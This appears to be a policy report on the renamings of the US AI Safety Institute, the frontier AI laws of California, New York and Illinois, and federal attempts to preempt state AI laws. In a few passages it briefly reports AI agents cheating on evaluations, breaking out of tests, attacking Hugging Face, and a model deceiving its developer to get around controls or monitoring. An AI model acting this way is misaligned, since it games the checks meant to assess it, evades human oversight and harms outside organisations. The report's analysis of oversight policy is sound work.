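One product of the Bletchley summit, the International AI Safety Report, kept both its purpose and the word "safety". Governments at the summit commissioned it as a scientific review of the risks from advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report before the Paris summit, and a second edition before the summit in India. The report is not binding, but officials have used it. When Kyle told Parliament's science committee that the renamed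 institute would still have to consider dangers from the models themselves, he cited the 2025 report in support.

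## The US AI Safety Institute, renamed twice

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, within days of Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, which has since changed its name twice. It still tests AI models, but it lost two directors between April and July 2026, and outsiders learn very little about the results of its tests on American models.

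### Why it outlived the order

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the institute as a product of Biden's order, which is only loosely true. The order assigned testing work to NIST, but the Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST, an agency that Congress founded in 1901. Revoking the order therefore ended the reporting requirement for companies but left NIST and its offices in place.

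The institute's funding also came separately. It received its first $10 million in March 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. Under Trump, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

This explains only how the institute survived Trump's first day in office. The commerce secretary could have closed it with an announcement at any time after that. The most likely reason he didn't is that the new administration had its own uses for a team that could test AI models. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the team work with American developers, according to NIST's news pages, and the team also began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models. Companies had little reason to want the institute closed, since testing was voluntary, and OpenAI asked the government to give the institute more money and responsibility.

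### The first renaming

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had no power to limit anyone.

The change of remit was real, though. Investing News Network describes the original job as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and developing standards for transparent, robust and reliable models. Lutnick's version kept some of this and added work on competition with other countries. The centre was to:

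- help companies write voluntary security standards
- make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluate models for risks to national security
- compare American and foreign AI systems, and look for backdoors in those of adversaries
- oppose foreign rules that the administration considered excessive

Under the current remit, given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, evaluators are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". AI safety advocates had wanted a public body to test for all three and to study loss of control, which the remit does not mention. The word "demonstrable" could exclude much of the research on loss of control, because nobody has yet observed the worst outcomes. The instruction to oppose foreign regulation also directly conflicts with what many advocates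 want.

By March 2026 the centre emphasised competition even more. In a presentation, NIST (2026) listed its five focus areas: adoption of AI in the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities could fit under secure deployment, but it was no longer the centre's stated purpose.

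The staff's work was closer to the original purpose than this list suggests. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety. The centre's research blog has covered how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which is relevant to the concern that a model might deceive its testers.

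Access to models also survived the first renaming and, on paper, grew to cover more leading developers under Trump than it had under Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since Biden's presidency. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had extended its partnership with the American and British institutes to tests of its AI agents, and that OpenAI credited the American side with insights into two new vulnerabilities. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for joint research and for testing before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives.

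The institute's consortium of outside organisations is harder to assess. It began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from its name and announced six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell what work it did or whether that work survived.

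### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. Four days later the White House removed him. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. The removal is well established, but that explanation comes from unnamed sources.

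Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was in charge when the centre signed the May agreements. Within weeks, the announcement of the agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they completed the executive order on model access that Trump signed on 2 June. None of the three companies is reported to have withdrawn from the agreements.

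The same sources described a more serious restriction the week after the signing. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order, though testing continued internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. There was also public evidence of the centre's declining status. A national security memo that the White House published the same week as the order mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre.

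The halt was not complete, because NIST published two assessments in July. The first, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluated a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The evaluators finished it 22 days after the model's release. They found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model from six months earlier in overall capability and one from four months earlier in cyber capability. Its safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models the evaluators had tested.

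The second was NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with Britain's AI Security Institute. It appeared before the Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the model's weights. According to the British institute's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models.

Both reports are quick, specific and public, which is what advocates wanted from a government tester. Both also concern Chinese models, as did the centre's published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and April 2026. This may be why the two reports could appear during the halt. A report on a Chinese model serves the administration's interest in competition without embarrassing an American company or revealing what its newest product can do. But American companies build most frontier models, so these reports leave out much of what advocates wanted a public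 body to examine.

Fall resigned after about three months, and the departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

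The original reason for the halt was to wait while the government carried out the June order. Officials finished the order's testing framework at the start of August, yet in mid-November NIST's list of AI news showed no model assessment newer than the one on Kimi K3. The centre had not stopped publishing altogether, since the list included new guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. That guidance is useful after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their tests, but the public cannot learn from it how dangerous any particular model is.

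### The second renaming

The centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord with AI companies. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the order, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. CNA was using the centre's new name by 12 October, so the renaming almost certainly happened in the two weeks after the order.

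The second renaming reveals much less about policy than the renaming of 2025. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* reproduces the first sentence of the old remit, which describes a contact point for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The new version changes this to "commercial SI systems" and is otherwise the same. The other tasks in the new remit match those that Lutnick set in 2025.

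The name could still mislead someone looking for evidence of advocates' influence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) explains that researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI system that outperforms people at every task, which no current system does. Trump's order applies the term to AI in general, so the centre gained no new duty to study the kind of system many advocates fear.

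### The move towards the White House

On 12 October, CNA relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Information attributed the plan to an unnamed White House official. An unnamed senior Commerce official told it that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre, around the time of Burns's removal. The White House and Commerce had not responded when CNA published its story.

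On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave partial confirmation from two unnamed former officials, who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of these accounts establishes that the three officials had formally changed jobs.

Critics see the change as a loss of independence. According to the Associated Press, they fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

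The opposing argument is that officials closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need for the move. The events of the summer give this argument some force, because independent testing is worth little if decision-makers ignore it. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre was only marginally involved in these decisions, although the controls formally came from its own parent department. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the capabilities at issue, and his staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. The decision instead came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

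The centre may also have had little independence left to lose. By October the White House had already removed a director and, if the Journal's sources are right, decided what the centre could publish. It did both while the centre still answered to Commerce, whose secretary is a political appointee.

But an institute can have influence while publishing its work. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes regularly, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Part of that difference comes from resources, since the British institute has more than three times the staff and a much larger budget.

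So far the evidence for lost independence is stronger. The centre has published fewer assessments, and nobody has pointed to a decision that it changed after moving closer to the White House. But a classified or informal recommendation would leave little trace, and the November report came only a few weeks after the move. The case for the move would be much stronger if assessments of American models began to appear, or if officials cited the centre's findings as a reason for delaying one.

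The September accord has each company hire its own outside auditor, which adds further uncertainty. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing would then play. A government tester could check the auditors' work, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

### What a statute would change

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current amount. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

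Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

If the centre were authorised in law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it by announcement, and its supporters in Congress would have a recognised programme to fund and oversee. But authorising $20 million does not provide the money, because Congress has to appropriate it separately. A legal basis also does not guarantee that an office can do its work. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service has had one since 1947 and still lost nearly all its staff in 2025.

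A statute that only established the centre would not fix its main weakness either. Transformer identifies this weakness as the lack of any law requiring companies or other federal agencies to act on the centre's findings. Fixing that would require further provisions, such as a right of access to models, a requirement to publish, or a rule that officials must consider the centre's results before deciding on a release.

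The bill had apparently not become law by late November. Its last recorded step is the committee vote, and on 24 November NIST was still using the name that followed Trump's order rather than the one in the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and supporters must introduce it again. The unanimous committee vote suggests that they could find support in both parties. They may have to accept preemption of many state AI laws to get a statute for the centre, since Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader framework that combines the two.

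### The six signs under three names

| Sign | AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None | None |
| Remit | Safety of advanced AI | National security risks, competition and adoption | Unchanged apart from vocabulary |
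| Money | First $10 million in March 2024 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | Elizabeth Kelly director from February 2024 | Two directors gone between April and July 2026 | Acting director; plan to move three senior officials |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with three more developers | No reported withdrawals, but little public information |
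| Published output | Joint tests with Britain, draft guidelines | Evaluations of Chinese models, with a reported halt in June 2026 | Guidance on incidents, but no new model assessment by mid-November |

The institute survived, if judged by its policy text and budget. No statute ever protected it, but no secretary has withdrawn the decision to keep a testing body at NIST, and its allocation is still $10 million, as in 2024. That money now has to cover more developers and far more capable models, so the steadiness is less impressive than it looks.

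Whether the centre has survived in practice depends on whether advocates wanted only testing or also published results. Government experts probably still examine advanced models before release, though the evidence for this comes mostly from unnamed sources. The centre has done poorly at telling the public what those experts found, because it published no assessment of a leading American model during the year in which such models broke into outside organisations.

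## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The American testing centre can only ask companies for access to their models, because Congress has given it no further powers. But between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a law that requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and the larger ones to publish a safety framework. These laws are much weaker than California's SB 1047, the first such bill that advocates got through a legislature.

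### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and cost over $100 million in computing power. A developer would have had to:

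- secure a model against theft and misuse before training it, and be able to shut it down completely
- write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- test whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and take reasonable care to add safeguards
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

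A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; or other harms of similar gravity.

The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

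This version was already a compromise. According to a legal summary by Bustamante, Wiener took advice from the industry in August 2024 and dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override required two thirds of each chamber, and the bill had fallen six votes short of that in the Assembly.

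In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous. He also thought the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI is developing.

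Those objections do not fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, because it uses the same computing threshold, also leaves out smaller models, and makes no exception for harmless uses of large ones. One real change was that SB 53 followed a June 2025 report by a group of experts he had convened after the veto. But the two bills differ most in how much they require of developers.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

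SB 53 kept the published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also kept a plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on future funding. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care, the audits, the rules for computing providers and the new board.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), places extra duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large one must also publish a framework that describes how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk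 is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The framework doesn't have to meet any minimum standard of safety. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for not following them. A promise is legally binding only while it remains in the framework. As under the Seoul commitments, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, which this law requires within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026.

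SB 53 was itself stronger two months before Newsom signed it. In July 2025, amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) added annual third-party audits from 2030, a late start that was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. In a second analysis, dated 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what legislators had since changed to meet opponents' concerns. The main changes were these:

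| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with annual advice from a state department |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
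| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

One change, however, broadened the law. The July version defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people, and the final version lowered the threshold to more than 50.

The lower penalty is hard to reconcile with the "severe consequences for bad actors" Newsom called for in his veto message. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and much less for the leading companies.

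### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The original bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement before the legislature passed the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

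The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Like SB 1047, it barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

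Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the promised amendment on 27 March 2026. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole article that the legislature passed in 2025, which never took effect, and replaces it with a new one.

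The new article closely follows SB 53, which contains no ban on deploying dangerous models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the core transparency requirements stayed largely intact, but that a revenue test replaced the one based on computing power. A start-up that spends billions on training before it earns much revenue would have been a large developer under the bill passed in June 2025, but is exempt from the main duties under the final law.

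New York's law also includes some provisions that California had given up. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. According to MultiState, the department may consider further reporting requirements, and large developers must pay for the office and file a disclosure statement every two years. The office can therefore strengthen the law without a new legislative vote, but an unfriendly administration could use the same power to interpret the law narrowly.

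RAISE should count as one policy win, weighted by its final text. Counting the December signature and the March amendment separately would record the weakening of the law as a second win.

### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois used the same template but added the audits that California and New York had removed. Representative Daniel Didech had included third-party audits in an earlier House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The legislature passed the final law, SB 315, in May 2026. The House vote was 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

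The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text, sets out how the audits will work:

1. A large frontier developer hires an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that auditors read it on company premises and may restrict note-taking.
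3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

This is more open than the White House accord of September 2026, under which auditors report to a committee of the company's board. But an Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass every audit.

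Illinois also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement includes information such as ownership, offices and contact details. This is registration rather than licensing, since the state does not assess the model before accepting the statement.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, final text | Illinois: SB 315 |
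|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one | Same duty, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
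| Independent audits | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees responsible for safety risks | None specific to AI | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
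| Effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

In California and Illinois, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, also deal with outside checks on AI. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let developers seek voluntary certification from state-approved private bodies, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither version required frontier developers to hire an auditor. The 2025 versions are a poor basis for scoring either bill because bills can change quickly, as SB 53 did when it lost its audit requirement within two months.

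### Signature and effect

A signature shows that advocates got a measure adopted, but companies have no duty to comply until the law takes effect. By 31 December 2026, 458 days will have passed since Newsom signed SB 53, 377 since Hochul first signed RAISE and 178 since Pritzker signed SB 315, for a total of about 2.8 years. Counting from the date each law takes effect gives only one year, all of it from California.

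The parts of Illinois's SB 315 also need to be dated separately. The requirements for incident reports, whistleblower protection and disclosure statements begin on 1 January 2027, while those for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. Giving the law its full weight from January 2027 would count the audits, its most distinctive provision, a year before any company has to comply with them. The first audit reports may appear later still, because auditors need a period of compliance to examine.

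The delay also gives opponents time to change a law before anyone has seen it work. New York replaced RAISE's original text during such a delay, and Colorado's legislature has also rewritten an AI law. A requirement may still have some effect before it begins, since a company that expects an audit in 2028 has reason to start keeping records in 2027. That effect would disappear if the legislature removed the requirement first.

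### SB 53's first year

Outsiders can see very little of what SB 53 did in 2026. There is no known enforcement action or incident report from the year. Levi and colleagues' July comparison of the three laws mentions no lawsuit or penalty in California, but their memo was about Illinois, so they had little reason to cover one. The lack of known incident reports is even weaker evidence that none were filed, because the law exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents, with details anonymised and combined.

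The frameworks and model reports are public, but their existence does not show that the law changed much. The legislature stated in SB 53 that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, and companies can comply by using the reports they already publish with new models. The law does make these practices harder to abandon, extend them to companies that had not adopted them, and punish false statements about them.

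The best test of the reporting rules in 2026 was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers only:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

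Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion from the attack, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the narrow definition of deception. SB 1047 would have been much more likely to cover the attack, because its definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Even the July 2025 version of SB 53 covered loss of control that caused only financial or property damage.

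Weakening the bill had its clearest practical effect when AI agents broke into another company. California's incident-reporting law was in force, but it may not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in. Illinois copied California's definition, so its shorter reporting deadline will not fix this problem.

### Strength and survival

California's two bills are the best evidence that advocates had to accept a weaker bill to get a law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for SB 1047. After the veto, they promised more work on legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Two of the three groups and the Secure AI Project then sponsored SB 53. Because these groups sponsored it, SB 53 is also a clear policy win.

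The weaker bill had broader support, but parts of the industry still opposed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic supported it alongside AI safety groups, civil society and labour. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Some groups may not have had time to respond to the last changes.

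SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 but had about as much support in the legislature. It passed the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. In the Assembly it passed by 45 to 7, with fewer opponents than SB 1047 but also three fewer supporters. Since the stronger bill already had a majority, the concessions were not needed to win one. They seem instead to have won the governor's signature. Similarly, New York's legislature passed the stronger version of RAISE, and Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it.

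It is much harder to tell which concessions were necessary. Newsom never said that he would have vetoed SB 53 over audits starting in 2030 or a $10 million penalty, and legislators removed both in the same round of changes. Concessions also don't always win support. Wiener weakened SB 1047 in August 2024, and Newsom still vetoed it.

Illinois is the main evidence that a stricter law isn't necessarily less likely to survive. Its law is stricter than California's, yet no member of the Illinois House voted against it, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) described it without criticism. The audits it requires don't start until 2028, which probably made them easier to accept. Two large states also had nearly the same rules already, so most of what the law required of companies wasn't new. Public concern had also grown after a spring in which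 AI models became much better at finding software flaws.

California's weaker law may therefore have helped produce a stronger one elsewhere. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core template. If SB 1047's supporters had refused anything less than the original bill, Illinois would have had no enacted law to build on. But states copy a template's gaps along with its duties, as happened with the definition of an incident.

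All of this evidence is about whether bills survive until the governor signs them. Weaker laws plausibly also last longer after signing, since companies have less reason to pay for a campaign against them. But these laws are too new to test this, and a federal law could override both strong and weak ones.

### The next governors

None of the three laws has yet been tested under a state government that opposes it. SB 53 has been law only under the governor who signed it, and the other two do not take effect until January 2027.

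California will have a new governor in January 2027 because term limits bar Newsom from serving again. Hochul and Pritzker faced no term limits and ran again in November 2026. A new governor could not repeal SB 53 alone, and the legislature is unlikely to repeal it soon, given the majorities that passed it.

Enforcement is less secure. In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, can sue for penalties. An attorney general who disliked the law could choose not to bring any cases, even while it remained in force.

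## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois are unlikely to repeal their frontier AI laws soon, but the federal government could end them. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to stop states from regulating AI. By December 2026, none of these attempts had displaced any of the three laws. Colorado, however, had replaced a different AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court.

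### How a state law can fall without repeal

A state law can lose its effect in four ways:

- Congress passes a statute that displaces it. This is preemption, and it rests on the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over state law.
- A court blocks it, either because it conflicts with existing federal law or because it violates the Constitution, for example by compelling speech or burdening trade between states.
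- The federal government withholds money until the state drops the law or stops enforcing it.
- State legislators rewrite it themselves to avoid a lawsuit or a loss of funds.

A state law that Congress has preempted can stay on the books for years, but it has ended because it no longer has legal force. If a state agrees not to enforce a law in return for a grant, the law formally survives but has no effect. If a legislature rewrites a law, it appears to have simply changed its mind, so it is hard to show how much federal pressure contributed.

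### The moratorium and the defence bill

The most far-reaching attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans included in a large budget bill in 2025. As federal law, it would have bound every state. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governors signed all three frontier laws after that vote, so the moratorium's defeat mattered more for those laws than anything that happened later.

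Attempts to override state AI laws continued after the lopsided vote. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a coalition of technology companies tried to get preemption into the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported on 2 December that the companies appeared to have failed. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were looking at other places. On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress.

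### Executive Order 14365

The order's text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses lawsuits, money and federal agencies against state AI laws:

1. The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
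3. States with laws on that list lose access to certain money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, which funds high-speed internet. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, not the money for building networks.
4. Other agencies consider making their grants depend on a state having no such law, or on a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasts.
5. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.
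6. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The order binds federal agencies but not the states. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order's text supports a narrow reading because it applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The task force also still has to persuade a judge.

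The proposed reporting standard is the part of the order most relevant to the frontier laws, which mainly require companies to publish and report information. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. A developer could try that free-speech argument against a duty to publish a safety framework. The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and states' own use of AI, from the preemption law that Trump's advisers are to draft, but it does not exempt catastrophic risk.

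### The White House framework and the FTC's theory

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was a recommendation to Congress and had no legal force. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed it. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

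The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote. Trump's order had allowed 90 days, as Moriarty (2026) notes, so the statement was more than three months late. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues, roughly, that people expect an AI system to pursue accuracy or whatever goal they have given it, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal deceives them. If a state law requires such steering, the FTC reasons, the company cannot obey both that law and the federal ban on deception, and the federal ban prevails.

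Steptoe, a law firm, describes the FTC's statement as guidance rather than a rule, though it could still influence companies and courts. EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced, and that it would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC's theory also depends on concealment. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the statement concerns "undisclosed objectives", so a company might be able to obey both state and federal law by telling users what it had done.

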